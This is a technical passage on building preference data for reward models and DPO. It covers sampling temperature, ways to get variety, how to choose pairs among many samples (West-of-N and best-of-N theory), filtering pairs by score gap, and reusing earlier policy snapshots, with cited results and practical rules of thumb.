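The best temperature may also depend on how many responses the developer samples. In the paper's main experiments, which sampled ten responses per prompt, the best of five settings for the same Mistral chat model was 0.8. The experiments differed in other ways too, but ten responses are much more likely than two to include a pair with a real difference, so a developer who samples more can probably use a lower temperature.

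### What happens at temperatures of 2 and 3

Li and Khashabi (*SIMPLEMIX*, 2025) went in the other direction. They sampled four responses to each of 60,000 prompts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, used a strong reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the chat model on these pairs with DPO. They then measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length, and the trained model's average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and instruction following.

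| Sampling | Mean reward of samples | Win rate | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 24.4% | 60.9 |
| *T* = 1 | −9.4 | 26.9% | 60.2 |
| *T* = 2 | −10.6 | 26.8% | 59.4 |
| *T* = 3 | −10.8 | 26.2% | 58.8 |

A similar run at *T* = 0.7, with top-p at 90%, reached a win rate of 27.3% and a benchmark average of 62.1. Histograms of the rewards at *T* = 0.7, 2 and 3 show the whole distribution moving down as the temperature rises. The extra variety consisted mostly of worse responses, and the researchers came to the same conclusion from reading samples.

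The win rates at *T* = 1, 2 and 3 are within a point of each other, and differences that small could easily be noise on a test of 805 prompts. The benchmark averages fall more steadily, and all three are below the model's starting point. High temperatures did not ruin DPO here, but there was no sign that they helped.

### Why the best temperature moves

In 2023, Meta found that the best temperature for its Llama 2 chat models changed during training, and concluded that it had to readjust the temperature along the way. The researchers sampled many responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and looked for the temperature that gave the highest top score. After reinforcement learning, the best temperature was 1.2 to 1.3 when they sampled between 10 and 100 responses.

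The formula suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning makes responses that already score well more likely, which tends to widen the gaps between logits. If training multiplied every logit by 1.25, sampling at *T* = 1.25 would give the same probabilities as *T* = 1 did before. Real training does not scale all logits equally, though. Meta observed that as the temperature rose, its trained models kept giving much the same answer to factual prompts, while their answers to creative prompts still varied. The same temperature may therefore produce duplicates for "What is the capital of France?" and varied responses for "Write a poem about Paris".

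Meta was looking for the best response out of many, not for two responses worth comparing. When only the best response counts, the best temperature rises with the number of samples. Jin and colleagues saw this on mathematics problems, where a low temperature gave the best chance that a single sample was correct, but a higher one gave the best chance of at least one correct answer in more than ten samples. A developer who needs an excellent chosen response for each prompt should therefore draw many samples at a fairly high temperature. A lower temperature is usually better for getting a plausible rejected response.

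### Mixing two temperatures

A developer can also sample the two responses at different temperatures. In NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, a Nemotron model answers each prompt once at *T* = 0.9 and once at *T* = 0.3. The same model then picks the more helpful and correct answer. NVIDIA uses two temperatures to make the responses distinct.

The recipe does make identical responses rarer. In the three-token example, two 20-token responses are identical 24% of the time if both are sampled at *T* = 0.3, but only 0.04% of the time if one is sampled at *T* = 0.3 and the other at *T* = 0.9. Nearly every pair also includes a careful, typical response, while the other response can still vary. But two samples at *T* = 0.9 would hardly ever be identical either, and the recipe comes without a comparison against using a single temperature.

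The risk is that the temperature itself predicts the label. Suppose a developer skipped the judge and always labelled the low-temperature response as better. For a single token with logit *z*, the log-ratio result gives an ideal score of

$$z\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{low}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{high}}}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

With temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9, each extra unit of logit adds 2.22 points. The reward model would learn to score responses by how predictable they are to the model that wrote them, and a policy trained against it would drift towards blander wording.

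In theory, this problem disappears if the judge reads both responses and ignores their order, because the sampling probabilities cancel out, as they do at a single temperature. In practice, the low-temperature response will usually win more often because it contains fewer slips, and a reward model trained on limited data may learn to recognize low-temperature text instead of learning to detect slips.

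NVIDIA's recipe brings the problem back in another way, because the high-temperature response always comes first in the judge's prompt. Suppose the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If the reward model can tell the two temperatures apart from the text, it learns to add log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, for the high-temperature style. The judge also runs at *T* = 0.9, so its verdict on a close pair may change between runs. NVIDIA suggests widening the gap between the temperatures if the judge returns many ties, but the output format only allows "A" or "B", so a tie would look like any other label. A wider gap would also make the temperature easier to detect.

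The developer can easily repair these faults by randomizing the order, allowing the judge to declare a tie, and running the judge at a low temperature. Adding pairs in which both responses have the same temperature also helps, because the temperature cannot predict the label in those pairs. As a simple check, the developer can count how often the lower-temperature response wins in pairs with different temperatures. If it wins 85% of the time, a reward model could reach 85% accuracy on those pairs just by recognizing the temperature, so the developer should measure its accuracy on the remaining 15% separately.

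### Other routes to variety

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it often changes an answer's wording but not its idea. Sampled text is also less varied than human text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared short continuations from three older families of open models with their training text. For OLMo, one of these families, the effective number of distinguishable continuations was 339 in the training text, 297 under plain sampling, and 219 when the model always picked the most likely token. The models' continuations were less varied than the training text under every decoding method tested.

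Li and Khashabi also tried repeatedly asking the model for another response that differed from all the previous ones, for instance in tone, strategy or conciseness. This did worse than any of their temperature settings. The mean reward was −10.8, about the same as at *T* = 3, and DPO on the resulting pairs lowered the win rate from the untrained model's 24.4% to 21.4%. The instruction requires a different response whether or not a good alternative exists, and if the first answer to a factual question is right, the easiest way to differ from it is to give a worse answer.

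Varying the examples in the prompt worked much better for Hsu and colleagues. They used an automatic optimizer to build several prompts, each containing a different set of worked examples of good search queries, and sampled from each. At *T* = 0.7, this raised the share of questions with a top-scoring query from 43.9% to 54.2% and the number of pairs from about 69,000 to 106,000. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four of the datasets with a relative of DPO and measured how many of the right articles it found after two searches:

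| Training data | Articles found |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% |
| No examples, *T* = 2.0 | 69.9% |
| One fixed set of examples, *T* = 2.0 | 70.8% |
| Varied sets of examples, *T* = 2.0 | 73.7% |
| Varied sets of examples, *T* = 0.7 | 78.1% |

Varied examples worked better than fixed ones at the same temperature, and with varied examples the lower temperature was better. The comparison is a little unfair to plain sampling, because it includes plain sampling only at 2.0, where the samples were already worse than at 1.35. The optimizer had selected each set of examples because it led to good queries, which may be why the method succeeded where simply asking for something different failed.

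A third approach varies the plan and keeps the wording steady. In *Intent Factored Generation* by Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), the model first writes a short plan, such as a few keywords or a one-line summary, at a high temperature. It then writes the full response from that plan at a lower temperature. For the question about the sky, one plan might be "air scatters blue light" and another "reflection of the sea", and each would lead to a fluent answer. The reasoning behind it uses an identity for entropy *H*, a measure of variety, where *i* is the plan and *r* the response:

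$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r \mid i) - H(i \mid r).$$

More variety in the plans, *H*(*i*), adds directly to the variety of the responses. A higher temperature for the wording increases the middle term, but if the temperature is too high, the responses stop following the plans. The last term then grows until it cancels the first, and the variety in the plans no longer adds to the variety of the responses.

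Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 182 programming problems. With ten attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 55 of them, against 48 with ordinary sampling, but with a single attempt it did slightly worse (30 against 34). When they set both temperatures to the same value, the advantage shrank on programming, chat and writing comments, but not on mathematics. First-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems depended heavily on the form of the plan. It was 60.0% with no plan, 70.5% with a dense summary of each step, 50.1% with a wordy plan and 35.3% with a single word.

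They also combined planning with DPO on an existing preference dataset. The model earned higher rewards than ordinary DPO at the same level of diversity, but scored worse on five measures related to toxicity. A developer who uses varied plans to generate pairs should expect some unpleasant responses, which could be useful as rejected responses if the labels are reliable.

In the most recent study, *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model propose several approaches to a problem, either as a plain list with estimated probabilities or as branches of a decision tree, and then write one solution for each. On 1,833 hard programming problems, with four samples each, the tree method solved 155, ordinary sampling solved 42, and ordinary sampling at *T* = 1.5 solved 60. They estimate that ordinary sampling at *T* =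 1.5 would need about 26 samples per problem to match the tree method.

Raising the temperature worked better on a second task, planning the next part of a story. Ordinary sampling found a plan that passed a low bar for quality for 1,921 of 6,295 passages, the tree method for 2,775, and ordinary sampling at *T* = 1.5 for 5,326. Even so, the models trained on the high-temperature plans did worse than those trained on varied approaches. Gurung and colleagues describe raising the temperature and varying the approach as complementary, and a developer can do both at once.

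Gurung and colleagues trained their model to imitate the sampled responses and used no pairs, so their work offers little guidance on how to label or match responses. But it does show that a model that commits to an approach before it writes can produce responses that differ in substance, and a reward model needs such differences in its training data. The responses must not contain traces of the instruction that sets the approach. Gurung and colleagues hid this instruction and discarded any response that mentioned it. If traces remained, and one approach won more often than the others, the reward model could learn to score responses by those traces.

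### Choosing the temperature on a small pilot

None of these experiments trained a separate reward model on pairs from different temperatures. The best temperature also depends on the model, the task and the number of samples, so running a small pilot is safer than copying a temperature from these experiments. The sizes below are rules of thumb.

1. Take about 200 prompts in the same mix as the full dataset, and sample eight responses to each at four or five temperatures between 0.4 and 1.4. Keep top-p or min-p fixed.
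2. Measure the duplicate rate, meaning the share of pairs that are identical or give the same answer in other words. Eight responses make 28 pairs per prompt. A program can find exact duplicates, and a model acting as judge can find most paraphrases.
3. Score all the responses with an existing reward model or judge, and compute the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt. A small spread suggests that the responses are about equally good.
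4. Read 100 responses at each temperature and count the incoherent ones. Then compute the spread again without them.
5. Have two people independently label the same 200 pairs at each temperature, and record how often they agree. The standard error is then about 3 points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between temperatures means nothing.

Agreement also gives an estimate of how reliable the labels are. If two annotators make independent errors and each gives the right label with probability *q*, they agree with probability *A* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Solving for *q* gives

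$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| *T* | Duplicates | Score spread | Spread without incoherent text | Incoherent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1% | 71% |
| 1.3 | 3% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 14% | 82% |

A temperature of 1.3 scores best on agreement and spread, but most of the gain over 1.0 disappears once the incoherent responses are removed, so annotators agree more there mainly because broken text is easy to reject. At 0.4, an agreement of 57% corresponds to *q* = 0.69, compared with 0.82 at 1.0. Since the average push on a pair at margin 0 is *q* − 0.5, a label at 1.0 carries about 1.7 times as much signal as one at 0.4. That leaves 0.7 and 1.0. If a program can check the answers, 0.7 is attractive because the pairs are harder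 and the labels stay correct, but 1.0 is better if people have to judge.

Exact duplicates are less of a problem than they may appear from the table, because a developer can delete them before anyone labels them, wasting only computing time. Paraphrases are a bigger problem because some will get past the filter, and annotators will have to choose between two versions of the same answer.

If the pilot results differ greatly between factual and creative prompts, the developer can set a separate temperature for each. It also makes sense to include some pairs sampled at the temperature that reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling will use, since the reward model will have to score responses generated at that temperature.

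The temperature was probably too low if the trained reward model barely beats chance on held-out pairs and annotators also disagree about those pairs. It was probably too high if the model does very well on held-out pairs but much worse on pairs of coherent responses.

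## Choosing which two of many samples to compare

A developer who samples ten responses to a prompt can form 45 pairs but usually trains on only one. The choice of pair determines how much the two responses differ in quality, and so which differences the reward model is trained on.

Most developers follow one of three rules, where *N* is the number of responses sampled:

- Random pairing takes any two responses and asks a judge which is better.
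- Best against random makes the best of the *N* responses the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the rest.
- Best against worst pairs the two extremes.

With *N* = 2, all three give the same pair. For larger *N*, we can rank every response the model might give to a prompt from worst (0th percentile) to best (100th). On average, *N* random draws divide this range into *N* + 1 equal parts, so the best draw lands *N*/(*N* + 1) of the way up and the worst 1/(*N* + 1). Each of the other draws is equally likely to fall anywhere below the best, so one chosen at random to pair with the best averages half its percentile.

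| *N* | Best | Random partner | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 33rd | 33rd |
| 4 | 80th | 40th | 20th |
| 16 | 94th | 47th | 6th |
| 64 | 98th | 49th | 2nd |

Drawing 16 samples instead of 4 widens the average gap between the best and worst responses from 60 to 88 percentile points. The average gap between the best response and a random other response grows only from 40 to 47 points, and it can never exceed 50.

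The rules also differ in how many comparisons they need. A random pair needs one. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15, and finding both the best and the worst takes 22, because finding the worst of the eight first-round losers takes seven more. Few developers would pay people to do this for every prompt, so they usually use a model to choose the pair.

### West-of-N: an existing model picks the extremes

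Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, were the first to use best-against-worst pairs to improve a reward model (the name combines "worst" and "best"). They started with a teacher, a model that reads two responses side by side and predicts which one people would prefer. The procedure was:

1. Train the teacher on half of the available human comparisons.
2. Take the prompts from the other half and sample 64 responses to each from the policy, at a temperature of 0.7.
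3. Run a tournament, with the teacher as judge, to find the best and the worst.
4. Add these two as a pair, with no further label.
5. Train a new reward model on an equal mix of human and synthetic pairs.

They compared this with two other ways of adding synthetic pairs, using 11-billion-parameter models and summaries of Reddit posts. The new reward model scored 64 summaries for each prompt, and the last column gives the share of prompts on which a separate judge model rated the highest-scoring summary above a single ordinary sample.

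| Synthetic pairs added | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples, labelled by the teacher | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

In experiments by Pace and colleagues, West-of-N raised accuracy by up to about 2.3%, while doubling the human data raised it by about 1%. They suggest that the human comparisons helped less because many of the responses compared were off-policy.

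Labelling two ordinary samples was slightly harmful because the teacher often gets close pairs wrong. It is much less likely to mislabel the best and worst of 64 samples. Pace and colleagues prove that if the teacher's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, the label on the extreme pair is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε once *N* is large enough. For ε = 0.1, that probability is at least 80%.

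However, the guarantee needs the limit on errors to hold for every pair, and picking the teacher's highest- and lowest-rated responses favours the ones it misjudges most. Suppose 40% of the policy's responses open with "Great question!" and the teacher always prefers responses with the phrase to those without it. If it labels two random samples, the phrase appears only in the chosen response in 48% of pairs. If it picks the best and worst of 16, this rises to 99.97%, and the new reward model can hardly learn anything else. A real bias would be weaker, but picking the extremes would still strengthen it.

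Pace and colleagues looked for this problem with up to 64 samples and did not find it. The labels' accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, kept improving as *N* rose. The gains were smaller with a weaker teacher, as the theorem predicts. But if GPT-4 shared one of the teacher's biases, such as a preference for long answers, this check would not have detected it.

A safer design lets a model pick the pair but gets the label from a separate judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pool of responses from 30 models. A group of small networks predicts a score for each response and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. One of the paper's methods draws a plausible score at random for every response and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. A large language model compares the two responses, and the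 networks are retrained on its judgments. If the networks overrate a response, the judge can reject it, so the label corrects their error instead of repeating it in the training data.

This approach needs only one comparison per prompt, whereas the ordinary best-against-worst rule requires judging every response. Melikidze and colleagues found that their two wide-gap methods beat the usual fixed rules for training reward models and for fine-tuning, and could match earlier results with as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

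### How *N* changes the scores

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, applied their earlier log-ratio result to these rules. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of the model's responses to a prompt that are worse than *y*. A response is the best of *N* only if the other *N* − 1 are all worse, which has probability *F*(*y*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. If the rejected response is a separate random draw, and no single response is very common, the ideal score is therefore

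$$r(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate *N* draws, the ideal score is

$$r(y) = (N-1)\log \frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Both formulas rank all responses correctly whatever *N* is. What *N* changes is the margin, which grows in proportion to *N* − 1 and so leaves more room for error. These are the margins for three pairs of responses that are each ten percentile points apart:

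| Percentiles | Best against random, *N* = 4 | Best against random, *N* = 16 | Best against worst, *N* = 4 | Best against worst, *N* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15th and 5th | 3.3 | 16.5 | 3.6 | 18.1 |
| 55th and 45th | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 95th and 85th | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 18.1 |

Comparing the best sample with a random one trains the reward model to separate bad responses from terrible ones much more widely than excellent responses from good ones. This is a drawback because best-of-*n* sampling and the later stages of reinforcement learning mostly require the reward model to choose among good responses. Comparing the best sample with the worst trains it to separate responses equally widely at both ends of the quality range.

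In practice both responses come from the same *N* samples, so the formulas are approximations. The theory also assumes that the judge never errs, so the worse response never wins and training could increase the margins without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have a fixed limit, the learned margins approach those in the formulas as *N* grows, and do so much faster when the best response is compared with the worst.

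The drawback of a large *N* is lower connectivity, meaning the training pairs cover fewer of the differences that matter in testing. When the best sample is paired with the worst, both responses come from the middle half of the quality range only if all *N* samples do. This happens in 25% of pairs at *N* = 2, 6% at *N* = 4 and one in 65,536 at *N* = 16. With a large *N*, the reward model therefore has to learn to rank ordinary responses from comparisons between extremes.

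Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy. Its error term is proportional to 1/(*N*²λ), where λ is the connectivity, so doubling *N* reduces this term unless the connectivity falls to a quarter of its previous value or less. The minimum connectivity they guarantee falls exponentially with *N*, but they do not prove that the actual connectivity falls that fast.

### Fewer wide pairs or more ordinary ones

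In a simulation with 16 items, a large *N* did better when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, *N* = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it beat *N* = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

For a test on real text, Pukdee and colleagues sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to pick the best response and to supply the labels for the test. Training on 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, and about as well when there were many. Three other generators gave the same broad pattern.

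*N* = 16 needs a quarter as many pairs as *N* = 2 but twice as many responses (32,768 against 16,384). Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are cheap. But finding the best of 16 responses takes 15 comparisons. They give an upper limit of log₂ *N*, which is 4 for *N* = 16, but this is the number of rounds in the tournament. The 2,048 pairs at *N* = 16 would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at *N* = 2. A large *N* saves human work only if people can spot the best of 16 at a glance, as they might with images, or if a model picks the pair and a person only checks the label.

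*N* = 2 overtook the larger values in the simulation but never did on real text. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less on real text because the test did not weight all responses equally. The reward models were also very simple. The researchers froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top, and a model that can learn few different functions needs less coverage to choose between them. A large *N* might do more harm to a reward model in which every parameter can change.

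Using Skywork as the truth also removes all labelling errors, which makes both *N* = 2 and *N* = 16 look better than they would in practice. The close pairs from *N* = 2 would have the noisiest labels, and with *N* = 16 a real judge would sometimes pick the wrong response as the best.

### Which responses to sample for which purpose

The formulas depend only on a response's rank among the generator's outputs, not on its true quality. The margin between two responses therefore depends on how often the generator produces responses whose quality falls between theirs, a share that Pukdee and colleagues call the between mass. If a generator hardly ever gives a mediocre answer to a dangerous request, a harmful answer and a barely acceptable one rank close together and get similar scores, however much worse the harmful one is. Adding mediocre answers to the pool widens the gap between their scores.

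A developer should choose the generator based on which distinctions the reward model needs to learn. Safety training needs many responses that are flawed but not dangerous, and reasoning training needs answers that are almost correct. General chat training needs responses spread across the whole range from middling to excellent, because a user's request might call for distinctions anywhere in that range.

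To test this, Pukdee and colleagues made responses in certain quality ranges more or less common before sampling, then trained reward models on 512 best-against-random pairs with *N* = 4.

- On safety data, accuracy was highest when low-scoring responses were more common, and it fell substantially when high-scoring ones were.
- On grade-school mathematics, having fewer medium-scoring responses helped and having more high-scoring ones hurt.
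- On general instructions, it helped to thin out the middle and upper range, where the responses had been bunched together.

The mathematics result looks like the opposite of the advice to sample near misses because the generator was already strong. Its typical response scored around 25, about the same as the correct answers in the test, while the wrong answers scored around 15. "Medium" responses were therefore mostly correct, and removing some of them left more room for near misses. So a developer has to compare the generator's scores with those of the test responses before deciding which score band to add to.

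These experiments are small, and the researchers say the score distributions provide weaker support for general instructions. The mathematics test also included only pairs in which Skywork scored the correct answer at least 2 points above the wrong one, so it contained no wrong answers that Skywork scored above the correct one.

### In DPO, the very worst response is a poor choice

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, compared rules for choosing DPO pairs. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and scored them with a reward model. From these they kept seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets, one for each pairing. They trained four starting models on each dataset separately and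 measured win rates corrected for length.

The best pairing in most cases was two standard deviations above the mean against two below. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual practice of pairing the best and worst of five. They repeated part of the experiment on this model with 400 samples:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
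|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4% | – |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about nine of the 400 responses lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so replacing the lowest response with roughly the ninth lowest improved the win rate by 7 to 11 points. The choice among responses between that point and the mean mattered much less. Pairs of high-scoring responses with similar scores did badly, perhaps because the reward model could not reliably rank them.

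The same problem appeared when Xiao and colleagues drew more samples and kept pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the training loss kept falling. They attribute the decline to overfitting on outliers, and argue mathematically that the gap between the two scores grows as √(log *n*), which saturates the loss. This argument is only suggestive, because it puts the external reward model's scores into a loss that depends on the policy's own probabilities. Another possibility is that the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is often broken text, which the policy can learn to avoid without improving its good answers.

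Their practical rule is to pair the best of all *n* samples with the worst of just five. With this rule, performance rose steadily as *n* increased to 200 for three of the models and to 100 for the fourth. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. The likely reason the rule still works is that, in the table, one standard deviation below the mean did almost as well as two.

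*DCRM* (2025) also departs from the widest gap in score, by taking into account how much the two texts differ.

### Filtering human-labelled pairs by their gap

The same question arises when the pairs already exist. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on all the pairs in a dataset. They then used it to compute the absolute difference between the two responses' scores in each pair, which they call the Preference Difference, and kept only the pairs with the largest differences.

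Their argument starts from the fact that a label says "better" or "worse" even when only, say, 70% of people would agree. Let *p* be the share of people who prefer the chosen response and Δ the margin. The loss computed from the single label then differs from the loss averaged over everyone's opinions, and the squared difference is

$$(1-p)^2\,\Delta^2.$$

Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with a high and consistent *p* are best because they make the first factor small. But the second factor grows with the margin and is zero for a tie, because either label then gives the same loss. If *p* matches the Bradley-Terry probability, the product of the two factors is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.07 at 1 and 0.001 at 5. By this measure, ties are as harmless as very clear pairs, so the derivation does not by itself justify discarding them.

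The experiments are more convincing. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 83% of the fifth with the largest differences, but on fewer than half of the fifth with the smallest. They then trained reward models on different shares of the dataset and used them for reinforcement learning. These are the win rates of the resulting policies against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4, with the best share for each method:

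| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

Filtering also helped DPO, raising the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. Keeping less than about half of the data generally made the policies worse again. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. When they instead kept the pairs with the smallest differences, accuracy fell below 50%.

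Filtering barely changed the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs. It raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, which is the average probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. But a model can score higher on this measure by being more confident without being right more often, which is not obviously an improvement. The better policies are stronger evidence that filtering worked.

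### Twelve thousand small reward models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, were able to do more than 12,000 training runs because their reward models were small classifiers that took a fixed numerical representation of each response as input. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and added random errors to its labels, more often when the two responses were close in quality. They judged each new reward model by the true quality of the response it scored highest out of 500.

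Sun and colleagues compared three kinds of pairs: two random responses, the two middle-ranked of ten, and the best and worst of ten. Training on the middle-ranked pairs often produced reward models that could not improve on the base model. They also report that random pairs had an average score gap similar to that of the middle-ranked pairs, and warn that random sampling may often have the same problem. That warning is probably a little too pessimistic. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 0.25 standard deviations for the middle two of ten, 1.13 for a random pair and 3.08 for the best and worst of ten. The gap for a random pair is closer to the smallest of these than to the largest, but it is still over four times as wide as the smallest.

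Sun and colleagues' own remedy was to compare responses to different prompts. This helped most when the responses to each prompt were similar, and did no clear harm when they were not. A fuller version of the study, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), proves that responses to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than responses to the same prompt. But the method needs an annotator who can judge whether an explanation of the sky's colour is better than a poem about Paris, and a person may find that question meaningless even though a reward model can score both.

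### Real and apparent disagreements

Label errors explain much of the apparent conflict about wide gaps. In the experiments of Pace, Lin, Sun and their colleagues, the labels on close pairs were often wrong, so wider gaps gave cleaner data. But close pairs worked well in Jin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where the labels were reliable.

One theoretical result favors close pairs. Sun and colleagues show that the error in the estimated margin between two responses can grow with 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the better response wins. This is 4 when both responses are equally likely to win and 101 when one wins 99% of the time. With only a few labels, it is hard to tell whether 99% or 99.9% of people prefer a response. But their experiments tested whether the reward model could find good responses, which requires ranking them correctly but not estimating the margins.

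*Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses pairs by Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information a dataset provides about a model's parameters. For a linear reward model, a pair contributes more if its two responses have very different internal representations and if it is uncertain which one will be preferred. At the same distance between representations, a pair with equal rewards contributes about 38 times as much as one whose rewards differ by 5. This measure therefore favors very different responses of similar quality, whereas the best-against-worst rule picks the two responses that differ most in quality.

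The results on extreme rejected responses seem to conflict. Xiao and colleagues found that DPO performance declined between 20 and 60 samples, while Pace and colleagues' reward models were still improving at 64. The most likely reason is that DPO changes the probabilities of the responses it trains on, so it may waste training on suppressing text that the policy almost never writes, whereas a separate reward model only has to give that text a low score. This is a guess, because nobody has run both kinds of training on the same pairs at these values of *N*.

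Studies also disagree about whether to discard close pairs that people have labelled. Lin and colleagues found that discarding them helped, but Pace and colleagues note that filtering by the labellers' confidence made Stiennon and colleagues' reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suspect that this was because the dataset became smaller, and add that a human label on a close pair may carry information that a model's label does not.

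It is also unclear whether clever selection is worth the effort. Melikidze and colleagues found large savings, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that an uncertainty-based method had trouble beating random pairs in DPO when both used the same number of labels. Selection can help more when the candidates differ more, and Melikidze and colleagues drew theirs from 30 models of very different ability, while the 2026 study sampled all of its candidates from the current policy.

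### A reasonable default

For a separate reward model, a sensible starting point is to sample about eight responses per prompt, use an existing reward model to pick the best and worst, and have a different judge label the pair. If the judge disagrees with more than a few percent of the picks, the developer should read those pairs, because they show what the existing model gets wrong. Spending perhaps a third of the labels on random pairs keeps some comparisons between ordinary responses in the data. These numbers are rules of thumb. For DPO, it is safer to use the worst of five samples as the rejected response, even when more are available.

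Held-out pairs of the best and worst responses are too easy to be a good test of the reward model. A more useful test set contains separate groups of pairs from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, labelled by careful annotators or a program. If accuracy is 95% on best-versus-worst pairs but close to 50% among the top three responses, the reward model can reject bad answers but will be little help in choosing between good ones. The developer should then add reliably labelled pairs from the top of the ranking before increasing *N*, the number of responses sampled per prompt.

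## Comparing a model with its own earlier versions

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so after each round the policy writes responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The usual fix is to sample new pairs from the latest policy, label them and retrain the reward model. But snapshots, the versions saved earlier in training, are still useful sources of responses.

Responses from older snapshots keep lower-quality examples in the data. A reward model trained only on the latest policy's polished responses would have little data on how to score clumsy ones, and a later policy could drift towards them. Older snapshots also add variety. Reinforcement learning concentrates a policy's probability on fewer responses, so two samples from a late policy are often nearly identical, while an earlier snapshot may still explain the colour of the sky differently.

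A developer can keep the pairs from earlier rounds, pair new responses with old ones, or do both. Keeping old pairs is not enough if every pair contains two responses from the same version and each version has a recognizable style. A reward model could then add any constant to the scores of all responses in the style of version 5 without changing the score difference within any training pair. In the terms of Pukdee and colleagues, connectivity is zero. The reward model can learn whether version 5 is better than version 1, and by how much, only from pairs that mix versions.

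### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this into a routine at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. The two responses could come from one model or from two. (The project's harmlessness data followed a different procedure.) The helpfulness data came in three parts, and the last column gives the accuracy of the final reward model, trained on all three, on held-out pairs from each:

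| Part | Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Initial assistant model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection-sampled | Best of several samples (usually 16) from the initial model, picked by a reward model trained on the base data | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

The online part took about five weeks, with roughly one cycle a week:

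1. Train the best policy possible against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers compare its responses.
3. Add the new comparisons to all the old ones.
4. Train a new reward model on the whole set, then a new policy, and repeat.

Bai and colleagues expected responses to become less varied as training went on, so they gave crowdworkers responses from several snapshots at once, some from different points in one training run and some from different cycles. The crowdworkers' choices between snapshots also showed which snapshots were better. Bai and colleagues did not measure how much variety this method added, and say only that it perhaps helped.

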